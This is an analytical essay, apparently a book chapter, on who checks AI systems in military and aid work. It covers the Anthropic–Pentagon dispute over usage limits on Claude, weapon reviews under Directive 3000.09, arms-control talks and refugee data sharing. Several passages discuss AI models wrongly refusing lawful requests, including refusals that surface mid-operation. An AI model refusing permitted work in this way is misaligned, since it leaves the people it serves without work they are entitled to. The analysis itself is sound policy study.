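Suppose, using invented figures, that Claude wrongly refuses one military request in 10,000 and that a military makes 100,000 requests a month. The military would see about ten wrongful refusals a month, but a test of 1,000 requests would have a 90 percent chance of finding none. Testers would need about 30,000 requests for a 95 percent chance of seeing even one. If the model wrongly refused only in one particular situation, random testing might never reveal the problem, but a tester who thought to try that situation would find it at once.

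The same formula applies to other mistakes. A model that confuses an ambulance with a troop carrier once in 10,000 images has the same 90 percent chance of passing a test of 1,000 images. So the arithmetic supports both the Pentagon's worry about hidden refusals and Anthropic's worry about trusting Claude with weapons.

### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon's first argument is about democratic authority. Voters elect the president and Congress and can hold them accountable for how the country fights, but nobody elected Anthropic. Hegseth told its executives that suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the department, and Trump wrote that decisions about fighting wars belong to the commander-in-chief. A company that builds trucks for the army does not decide where soldiers may drive them. If every software supplier could add its own prohibitions, the military would have to plan around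 different private rules that no legislature had debated and that a supplier's new chief executive could change.

The second argument is about operations. In the majority opinion, quoted in Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), Katsas described the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing important operations to fail. A commander can plan for a known limit but may lose people if it first appears in the middle of a battle. Michael also said that at a meeting on 4 December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had expected the department to call them in real time whenever it needed an exception. If that is accurate, it is the strongest fact on the Pentagon's side, since an officer under attack cannot wait for a company to approve an exception.

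At the hearing in May, the judges linked this to the technology itself. Judge Katsas called the model "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. If nobody can inspect a model well enough to rule out a hidden limit, the buyer has to trust the people who trained it. Thayer (2026), in the America First Policy Institute statement *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, criticized Lin for giving too little weight to the uncertainty of having a vital supplier keep control over lawful military uses. The problem also affects contractors. Michael asked on CNBC who is in the Pentagon's supply chain "besides weapons developers", and said that Anthropic's terms ruled out weapons development and battlefield management. Those restrictions go beyond the two prohibitions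 that Lin says Anthropic insisted on in the negotiations.

These are good reasons for the Pentagon to switch suppliers, which Amodei repeatedly offered to help it do, but weaker reasons to call Anthropic a security risk. The government conceded in California that Claude is no riskier than any other black-box model, so the opacity that worried the judges would be an equal concern with a supplier that accepted the clause. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented in Washington, wrote that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. A company planning to sabotage its customer would have had little reason to argue publicly over the wording for months.

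### Anthropic's case

Anthropic based its argument about weapons on the designer's knowledge of how the product fails. Amodei told Michael in January that the company's proposals came from its understanding of Claude's "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", not from second-guessing how the military runs its operations. Anthropic believed that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake. After Minab, it reportedly emerged that Pentagon staff had expected Maven to flag old intelligence, which it did not do, so those who commission a system can misjudge what it does. But Anthropic's argument supports a warning better than a veto. A truck maker can tell the army that an axle will break above ten tonnes and leave the army to decide whether to risk it. The argument also weakens if models become more reliable, and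 Lin's summary of Amodei's emails gives no error rate to show how far Claude was from being reliable enough.

On surveillance, Amodei wrote that AI changes what is possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". An agency might lawfully obtain many separate pieces of information about a person, each revealing little. Software can read and combine them for millions of people at once. That would once have required a huge number of clerks, so there was less need for a law against it. If he is right, "any lawful use" permits things that legislators never considered and that are lawful only because nobody has banned them yet. Anthropic added that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended, which would be drift in the ordinary sense.

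A software company has no special expertise in how much a government should know about its citizens. That is a political judgement, and the Pentagon can fairly reply that Congress should make it. Anthropic's best answer is that it was declining to supply one product for one purpose, not deciding the matter for the country, and that the Pentagon could go elsewhere. That answer becomes less convincing if only a few companies can build such models and all of them refuse, because their refusals would then amount to public policy.

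Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, also wants Congress to pass two laws on weapons. One would give a person at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous system uses lethal force, with exceptions for urgent defence. The other would require suppliers to document a model's known failures and appropriate uses before the military signs a contract. This second law would inform the military of what the supplier knows without letting the supplier overrule it.

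### What rival suppliers accepted

Hegseth told Anthropic that many other suppliers had never raised the concerns it did. Under his January memorandum, those suppliers had little room to raise them in a new contract. Within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the department with AI. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei wrote that the agreement included a "safety layer", which he dismissed as "safety theater". He was writing about a competitor on the day Anthropic lost the Pentagon as a customer, so his opinion is not independent evidence.

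If OpenAI did put its protection into software, its approach differs from Anthropic's, and its control depends on who runs the filter. If OpenAI runs it, the company could block requests that the contract allows, which would give it more practical control than Anthropic ever had over Claude Gov. It would have less if the Pentagon runs the filter and can switch it off. The term "safety layer" could describe either arrangement, so it doesn't show which one the two sides agreed to. Some employees of OpenAI and Google evidently thought the issue went beyond one company, because they filed a brief in their personal capacities supporting Anthropic.

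### No contract covers everything

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019) connected the problem of incomplete rewards to contract law. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who co-wrote the theorem about incomplete rewards described earlier, wrote the paper with the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield. Economists have long held that real contracts are incomplete because people cannot foresee everything, writing down unlikely cases takes time and money, and a court may be unable to check some of the things that matter most. A reward function is incomplete for much the same reasons.

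Contracts between people work despite their gaps because social expectations and courts help fill them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare a robot with a human worker, each told to carry boxes across a room with a vase in the way. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes may knock the vase over. The worker walks around it, although her contract has no term about vases, because she knows what her employer and other people would expect. If she and her employer later disagree, a court can read an unwritten term into the contract. Machines lack most of this background, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that designers need to find ways to supply it.

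When no rule or custom fills a gap in a contract, someone must have the right to decide, which economists call residual control. "Any lawful use" mostly gives residual control to the government, whose lawyers decide first what is lawful, even though the phrase can sound like a complete specification. Anthropic's version gave the government nearly as much control. The military could do whatever the contract did not prohibit, and the two sides would have had to argue only about borderline cases under the two prohibitions. The call that Michael described, by contrast, would have let the supplier decide such cases during an operation.

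### A rescue that looks like surveillance

Suppose an earthquake destroys part of Los Angeles. Soldiers are digging, and a colonel wants Claude to rank the collapsed buildings by how many people are probably trapped in each. To do this, Claude would combine the phone locations of two million residents with drone images and the lists of people who have reported themselves safe. Emergency law allows this. The contract prohibits "mass surveillance of Americans", though nobody who drafted it had search and rescue in mind.

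Two weeks later another official asks to keep the phone data and use it to find people wanted by the police. Suppose this is lawful too.

| Arrangement | The rescue list | The police list |
|---|---|---|
| Any lawful use | Goes ahead | Goes ahead |
| Prohibition, read literally | Stops, or waits for Anthropic to grant an exception | Stops, if officials obey the contract |
| Prohibition, read by its purpose | Goes ahead | Probably stops |
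| Refusal trained into the model | Depends on how the colonel words the request | Depends on the wording, so an official could describe it as a rescue |

The third row gives the result most people would probably want. A court could reach it by asking what the prohibition was for, but that might take months, and people trapped under concrete may have two or three days. The residents have the most at stake in both requests, but they are not a party to the contract. Many would be glad for the army to track their phones on the first night and angry to learn it was still doing so a month later.

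The contract could therefore say who decides at once and who reviews the decision afterwards. It might let a commander do anything lawful that is needed to save lives, provided that she tells Anthropic within a day, uses the data for nothing else and deletes it after 30 days. An independent judge would rule on any further use. The Pentagon might object that even a duty to notify gives a supplier some influence over its operations, and Anthropic might object that a government can call almost anything an emergency. Both objections have some force, but the clause would let the digging start without first contacting Anthropic, and the judge who rules on the police request would work for neither side.

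Anthropic could still help on the first night. It might know that Claude often makes mistakes when a whole family's phones are registered in one person's name, and so may report one person trapped where there are five. The crews need to know that before they choose where to dig, and Anthropic can tell them without having any right to stop the search.

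## Rules that militaries and aid agencies set for checking systems

The limits that Anthropic fought over were terms in one contract, and another supplier could sign a contract without them. Standing rules apply to every system of a given kind, whoever builds it, and specify who must check it. The American military's main rule can stop a weapon before it reaches the field, but the Patriot and Maven probably would not have had to pass its strictest check. Aid agencies rely mostly on their own policies, and a UN agency that breaks one seldom has to defend itself in court.

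### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *weapons autonomy*, the directive aimed to reduce failures that could lead to "unintended engagements". The causes of such failures include human error, coding errors and poor communications.

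The 2023 version of the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* covers both autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which attack only targets that a person has selected. Designers of both kinds must let the people in charge apply "appropriate levels of human judgment". A person doesn't have to approve each attack. An officer who chooses the area, the hours and the type of target, then leaves the weapon to find the targets, may have exercised enough judgment. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, notes that this standard falls far short of the "meaningful human control" that campaigners want.

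| Check | Who does it | When | Against what | If the system fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | The service developing the weapon. For some programmes, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation also judges the results | Before fielding, and after later changes | Whether it works as expected in realistic conditions and attacks only within the limits the commander intends | The service may not back a weapon that falls short of the directive |
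| Senior review | The vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and two under secretaries | Before formal development, and again before fielding | The directive, and the scope of any earlier approval | Development or fielding cannot go ahead |
| Legal review | Military lawyers | When a service acquires or modifies a weapon | American and international law, especially the law of war | The service may not back an unlawful weapon |
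| Monitoring | The service, with the Pentagon's research and testing officials | After fielding | Whether the design or the surroundings have changed | The service tests again |

The testing standard captures intent more closely than most specifications do. A weapon must finish an attack within a time, an area and other limits "consistent with commander and operator intentions", and if it can't, it must break off or ask the operator. But testers can check this only if someone tells them in measurable terms what the commander intends. The policy also describes realistic testing mainly in terms of enemies who adapt and take countermeasures. Testing against such enemies would not have exposed the fault that killed the crew of ZG710, which appeared when a friendly aircraft followed the published route home.

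Several kinds of weapon need no senior review, including semi-autonomous weapons and autonomous weapons that defend a base, or a crewed ship or vehicle, against a sudden or massed attack. The autonomous weapons are exempt only if an operator supervises them and they attack objects instead of people. A Patriot battery in automatic mode closely fits this description. The exemption is reasonable because these weapons often have only seconds to act, and they still need testing and a legal review. But it depends on what the weapon is meant to hit, so it could cover a system like the Patriots of 2003, which were meant to hit missiles but destroyed two aircraft with people inside.

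If a weapon is exempt from senior approval, commanders must still get that approval before using it for a job outside the exemption. For example, sending a gun that guards an airfield forward with an attacking column would require a new review. The rule directly addresses drift that begins with a change of use, but it relies on the officer noticing that the job has changed.

The directive applies only to weapons. Maven seems to fall outside it because it recommends targets to people who then approve them. A scoring program like Lavender probably would too if the US military used it. The errors that such software passes on can kill as many people as a faulty weapon, but the directive doesn't require a senior official to approve the software.

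In urgent cases the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review, but not the legal one. A legislative provision, AGORA's *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, would amend the part of US law that governs the armed forces to require notice of such waivers. Someone outside the Pentagon would then learn that the senior review had not taken place, though the notice would not stop the waiver.

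### Faster adoption and fewer testers

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), says "undue bureaucracy" under earlier presidents slowed the adoption of AI. If the Pentagon met the deadline, it replaced the 2023 version by 3 September.

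A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, warning that a rushed update could shorten testing and lead to more friendly fire and civilian deaths (Gallego, 2026). He added that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing civilians in an allied country so that the country would expel American forces. He also asked how the update would guard against mistaken recommendations from decision-support systems, which the 2023 directive does not cover.

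The memorandum calls for "rigorous security and functionality measures" and gave officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security work. Standard methods could help, since each service would otherwise invent its own, but their usefulness will depend on who runs the tests and how much time the testers get.

In May 2025 US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to cut its staff by about half, to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, and to stop using contractors. He described the work he was cutting as redundant. The office approves test plans for major programmes and judges whether the results support the armed services' claims. With fewer staff, it can review fewer plans closely.

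The Pentagon is also changing who tests autonomous weapons. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth created Project Agincourt, which is to prepare a new military command for autonomous warfare by October 2027. According to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, one office will handle development and developmental testing, and a task force will handle operational testing, training and deployment. A Senate bill would create a similar command with its own authority to conduct operational tests.

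An advantage of this arrangement is that the people who will use a weapon are well placed to validate it, because they know the conditions it will face and testers at a distant range may not. But a task force whose job is to deploy weapons quickly has an incentive to approve them. The Army has also ordered faster fielding of autonomous combat vehicles and artillery by fiscal year 2028, so the number of systems to test is probably growing while the independent office shrinks.

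In the targeting doctrine it approved in April, the Pentagon foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". At present, a person initiates them. The Pentagon accepts that future war may require completely autonomous systems and that this needs clear ethical guidelines, but the doctrine does not include them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always involved in critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. The official was describing current practice, which may change under the doctrine.

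### Legal review of a weapon that keeps changing

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires states that have joined to determine whether international law would prohibit using a new weapon in some or all circumstances. They must do this when they study, develop, acquire or adopt the weapon. Each state conducts its own review, usually through military lawyers, and judges the weapon by its normal or expected use. If the law would forbid only some uses, the lawyers can attach a limit, such as a ban on firing the weapon in towns.

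The protocol sets no penalty for a state that skips the review and does not require states to publish their results. Only a minority of its members have shown that they review weapons systematically. The United States has not joined the protocol but reviews weapons under its own rules. Directive 3000.09 also requires reviews of weapons that a service modifies.

Unlike a rifle, which stays much the same after lawyers approve it, software may change. The X-62A's engineers, for example, updated its software between test flights. No legal office could hold a full review after each flight, so someone has to decide which changes require one. US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires a new senior review when a weapon's algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ so substantially from what officials approved that the approval no longer covers them.

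Small changes can add up to a substantial one. Suppose that lawyers approve a weapon for attacking military trucks, which it recognizes partly by a minimum length of 6 metres. It keeps missing trucks that stand half under trees, so each update lowers the minimum by 3 percent. After $n$ updates the minimum, in metres, is

$$6 \times 0.97^n$$

The first update lowers the minimum length by 18 centimetres and later ones lower it by less, so an engineer who compares each version with the one before could reasonably call every change minor. After ten updates the minimum is 4.4 metres, short enough to include a family car, and after twenty it is 3.3 metres, which is shorter than almost any car on the road.

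The directive rightly compares the weapon with what officials approved, not with last month's version. But the comparison works only if someone kept a record of the approved limits, which requirements tracing is meant to ensure. It is harder still for a program that learns, because retraining may change how the weapon behaves without changing any number that a lawyer could look up. A service could run the same few thousand test scenes after every update and send the weapon back to the lawyers whenever the results changed by more than an agreed amount. That would catch the shrinking truck, but not a mistake in a scene nobody had thought to include.

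A Pentagon instruction in force since 8 September 2026 may make such changes easier to trace. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that a person must review and approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical functions, and that teams must record the models and main datasets they used to write or test software. A reviewer could use these records to see how the software was developed, but would need other evidence to tell which targets it would now attack.

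### Two more years of talks in Geneva

The rules above are national, apart from the general duty in Article 36. Countries have tried for more than a decade to agree on international rules under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

Their latest review conference, in Geneva, ended early on Saturday 21 November 2026 with an agreement to keep working for two more years. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports that a group of government experts will develop an instrument on autonomous weapons in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol or something weaker.

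Before the conference, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations on rules, according to *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report published by WFTV. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 countries in favour of a treaty. The United States and Russia opposed a binding text, according to Swiss radio and television, cited in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", so the conference chose a softer verb, which English-language reports give as "develop" or "elaborate".

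The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, said the conference had missed an opportunity. It wants a binding ban on autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects or target people, and restrictions on the rest, according to Anews. It urged governments to act on a resolution that 163 states had supported in a UN General Assembly committee the month before. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement", although the secretary-general had wanted a binding agreement by the end of the year.

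The previous review conference, in 2021, ended in much the same way. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) blamed mainly Russia, the United States, India and Israel for blocking negotiations, and counted 40 countries that had called for new law. That conference allowed only ten days of talks the following year. The new mandate is longer and specifies an instrument as the intended result, and the experts have already agreed on some of the elements. Support has grown a great deal since 2021, but decisions require consensus, so the number of supporters doesn't determine the result.

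The existing law of war applies to autonomous weapons, as opponents of a treaty argue, and it already forbids attacks on civilians. But it doesn't prescribe how to test whether a weapon can tell a civilian from a soldier, and Article 36 lets each state keep its tests and their results secret. A treaty could require particular tests or give other states access to the results.

Supporters could also take the issue to the General Assembly, or negotiate separately, as governments did when they banned anti-personnel mines in 1997. Such a treaty could be strict, because no opponent would have a veto, but the biggest makers of autonomous weapons would probably stay out. The mine ban changed what many armies were willing to use even though the United States, Russia and China never joined. But such a rule can weaken under threat, and in 2025 five countries bordering Russia gave notice that they were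 leaving the treaty.

Even the ban that the Red Cross wants would probably not cover Lavender or Maven, because a person formally approves each strike. It might cover a Patriot in automatic mode, depending on what the drafters meant by "unpredictable".

### What aid agencies check, and who decides

Aid agencies' checks come from their own policies, donors' funding conditions and, for charities, the data protection laws of the countries where they work. The agencies have no equivalent of the Pentagon's senior review.

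The SAFE AI project (Standards and Assurance Framework for Ethical AI) aims to give aid agencies a common way to check AI tools and to involve the communities that will live with them. CDAC Network, an alliance that promotes communication with people in crises, leads the project with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for data science and AI, and the consultancy Humanitarian AI Advisory, with British government funding. None of these bodies can compel an agency to take part, so each agency decides what happens when a tool fails a check.

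Involving communities might have helped in Malawi, where nobody asked the people who knew what was in the fields. How much it achieves depends on which decisions are still open when the agency asks. Suppose an agency buys a program that answers refugees' questions about clinics, papers and food, then holds meetings with 600 people in a camp. They choose its name, languages and opening message, but head office has already signed a contract for one company's model and decided to accept up to 5 percent wrong answers.

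With 20,000 questions a month, a 5% error limit allows 1,000 wrong answers. The supplier could make the program refuse to answer whenever its confidence was low and pass the question to a clerk.

| Setting | Wrong answers a month | Questions that wait a day for a clerk |
|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 1,000 | 0 |
| Refuse when unsure | 200 | 3,000 |

A mother with a feverish child might prefer an answer now, while someone whose papers expire next week might wait to be sure. They could give the agency useful advice on how much error to accept, and perhaps ask for different settings for different subjects. The agency could not use that advice in its meetings because the tolerance for error was not on the agenda, though it could still report that it had consulted 600 people.

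Some decisions, such as the technical comparison of companies' models, have to stay with the agency and its specialists. Refugees cannot easily compare the security of two models, the donor may hold the agency responsible for a data breach, and the loudest people at a meeting don't always speak for the rest. But choosing between a quick answer and a reliable one needs no engineering knowledge, and a bad choice harms the people who ask the questions. An agency that wanted their view to count would hold the meetings before it signed the contract, and would write into the contract its right to change that setting or leave.

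The terms of such contracts are often private. In February 2019, the World Food Programme (WFP) announced a five-year, $45 million partnership with Palantir, the company that later built Maven. Privacy and aid organizations asked WFP in an open letter to reconsider the partnership and publish its terms. WFP replied that Palantir would have no access to data that identified the people it fed. Without the contract, neither outsiders nor the families on WFP's lists could check whether this was true.

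### The Rohingya registration

Even after an agency has thoroughly checked a system for one purpose, someone can use its data for another, so many data protection policies limit reuse. A 2015 policy of the UN refugee agency, UNHCR, requires staff to collect personal data for specific, legitimate purposes and bars them from using it in ways that conflict with those purposes. Before agreeing to a data transfer that could harm refugees, staff must assess its effect on those refugees' data protection. The head of UNHCR's office in the country is normally responsible.

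More than 700,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, fled from Myanmar to Bangladesh after Myanmar's army attacked them in August 2017. From 2018 UNHCR and the government of Bangladesh jointly registered them, recording their family details, photographs and fingerprints, and gave each a "smart card" for receiving aid. In June 2021 Human Rights Watch reported that Bangladesh had sent Myanmar's government the names of at least 830,000 refugees, along with fingerprints and other data, so that Myanmar could decide who was eligible to return. Myanmar had approved about 42,000 of them for return.

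Human Rights Watch interviewed 24 refugees. Almost all said that UNHCR staff had told them they needed to register to get aid, and had not mentioned sharing their data with Myanmar. They received a receipt in English with a box recording that they agreed to the sharing, but only three of them could read English. Some people whom Myanmar had approved for return said they went into hiding because they feared being sent back.

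UNHCR denied wrongdoing. It said staff had separately and expressly asked each family whether Bangladesh could share the family's data with Myanmar, explained why, and told people they would get the same help whatever they answered. Some had refused, and UNHCR had registered them anyway. It defended the sharing as a way to support the refugees' right to go home if they chose to, since Myanmar had long denied that they belonged there.

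Twenty-four interviews cannot show how many of more than 800,000 people misunderstood. Human Rights Watch did not choose the interviewees at random, and they were recalling a conversation from two or three years earlier. UNHCR described the procedure that its staff were supposed to follow, but that is not evidence of what they did. Both accounts could be accurate if a clerk with a long queue read out a question about Myanmar and the refugee took it as another condition for getting food. Even after a clear explanation, a refugee who depends on the card would find it hard to refuse.

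The assessment that UNHCR's policy required could have caught this. An assessor would have had to ask what Myanmar might do with the list, and whether people could freely refuse at the same desk where they applied for food. According to Human Rights Watch, UNHCR carried out several risk assessments but not the full one its policy describes. Asking about repatriation on another day, in another room, would have cost more but made the choice clearer.

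Mistakes in sharing refugees' data are harder to undo than a wrong poverty score. UNHCR cannot make Myanmar delete the 830,000 names it received, and refugees cannot change their fingerprints. Limits on reuse therefore protect people mostly when they are applied before the data is first transferred.

### The two sectors compared

| | Armed forces | Aid agencies |
|---|---|---|
| **Legal force** | The law of war binds every state, and Article 36 binds those that joined the protocol. Directive 3000.09 binds the Pentagon, which can change or waive parts of it | National data law binds charities. UN agencies mostly follow their own policies, and shared frameworks are voluntary |
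| **Independence of the checker** | Testers and lawyers usually work for the department that wants the weapon | The office running the programme usually makes the first check. Donors often pay outsiders to evaluate it later |
| **Publication** | Reviews are mostly secret, though the operational test director publishes a version of his annual report | Evaluations are often public, but contracts and formulas often are not |
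| **Remedy for those harmed** | Payments at the military's discretion, and rarely a successful lawsuit | Complaints and, in some programmes, appeals. National courts generally cannot hear claims against UN agencies |

The military has stronger checks before a system is used. A service may not field an autonomous weapon without the required signatures, while an aid office can usually start using a new tool with its own manager's approval. The aid sector has better checks after something goes wrong. Oxford Policy Management was able to criticize African Risk Capacity publicly and in detail, using the agency's own records, whereas the inquiry into the Minab school strike was still secret seven months after its author submitted it.

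Neither sector offers much to the people harmed. Trump's memorandum states that it creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the United States, which is standard wording for such orders. So a family whose house an autonomous weapon hits cannot use the memorandum to sue the Pentagon for skipping a test. UN agencies have immunity so that governments cannot use their own courts to obstruct aid or punish staff, which is a serious danger in some countries where the agencies work. The immunity also prevents refugees from suing an agency that has failed them. An independent panel could hear their claims and award compensation without exposing the agency to a hostile government's judges, if the agencies agreed to pay.

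Appeals over cash aid can correct some factual errors, even when the remedy is weak. A person killed by mistake cannot appeal, so checks made beforehand matter more in war than in aid.

### When checking costs lives

People may die waiting for a system that a review has delayed. The Pentagon has made this argument most fully about defences against drones. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, Hegseth signed a memorandum on 28 September 2026 requiring officials to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using such a defence. They should grant temporary approvals when tests indicate a low or manageable risk, and accept test results from other parts of the government. Anyone who refuses a request must sign an explanation, and if an official doesn't respond within 30 days, the requester must notify Hegseth's office.

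The first version of Hegseth's counter-drone guidance generally gave lawyers ten days to review a weapon once they had the information they needed. It also barred services from repeating a safety review of the same system in the same configuration and use unless a material change created a new risk, according to *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's reprint of the Pentagon's announcement. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reported in November that Hegseth had since issued a corrected version.

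Whether a review is worth the wait depends on how many lives the system would save. Suppose that it would save $b$ lives a month and the review takes $T$ months. There is a probability $q$ that the system has a serious fault, which would kill $L$ people before anyone corrected it, and the review finds such a fault with probability $c$. The review saves more lives than it costs if

$$qcL > bT$$

In the invented example below, a gun that shoots down drones has a 5 percent chance of a fault that would make it hit a helicopter carrying ten people. A ten-day review would find the fault four times in ten, and a six-month review eight times in ten. At a base under frequent attack the gun would save 0.2 lives a month, and at a quiet base it would save 0.02.

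| Base | Review | Lives saved by finding the fault | Lives lost by waiting | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under attack | 10 days | 0.20 | 0.07 | +0.13 |
| Under attack | 6 months | 0.40 | 1.20 | −0.80 |
| Quiet | 10 days | 0.20 | 0.01 | +0.19 |
| Quiet | 6 months | 0.40 | 0.12 | +0.28 |

For the same gun, the long review is the best choice at the quiet base but a bad one at the base under attack. The calculation doesn't favour skipping the review at either base. The argument about delay therefore supports quick reviews and temporary approvals where people are dying, but gives little support for rushing a system that nobody urgently needs.

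The Pentagon's memorandum covers defences in American airspace, where friendly aircraft vastly outnumber hostile drones. As with the Patriots in Iraq, most alarms there could be false even if the error rate is low. Using another service's test results saves time and is safe if the new site resembles the old one. But tests at a desert range don't establish that a gun won't target an air ambulance over San Diego. The memorandum requires the earlier approval to match the new use, but the people who judge the match will be working to a deadline and must justify any refusal to the task force that coordinates counter-drone work.

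Aid agencies also have to choose between checking a system fully and using it quickly. Togo's government had weeks to get cash to people during the pandemic, and a year of consultation and procurement review would have left them without aid. But it could have used the scores based on phone data to decide who got the first month's payments, and spent that month telephoning a few hundred of the people it had turned down. A temporary approval like this needs an end date and someone responsible for withdrawing it if the calls show that the scores wrongly excluded many people.
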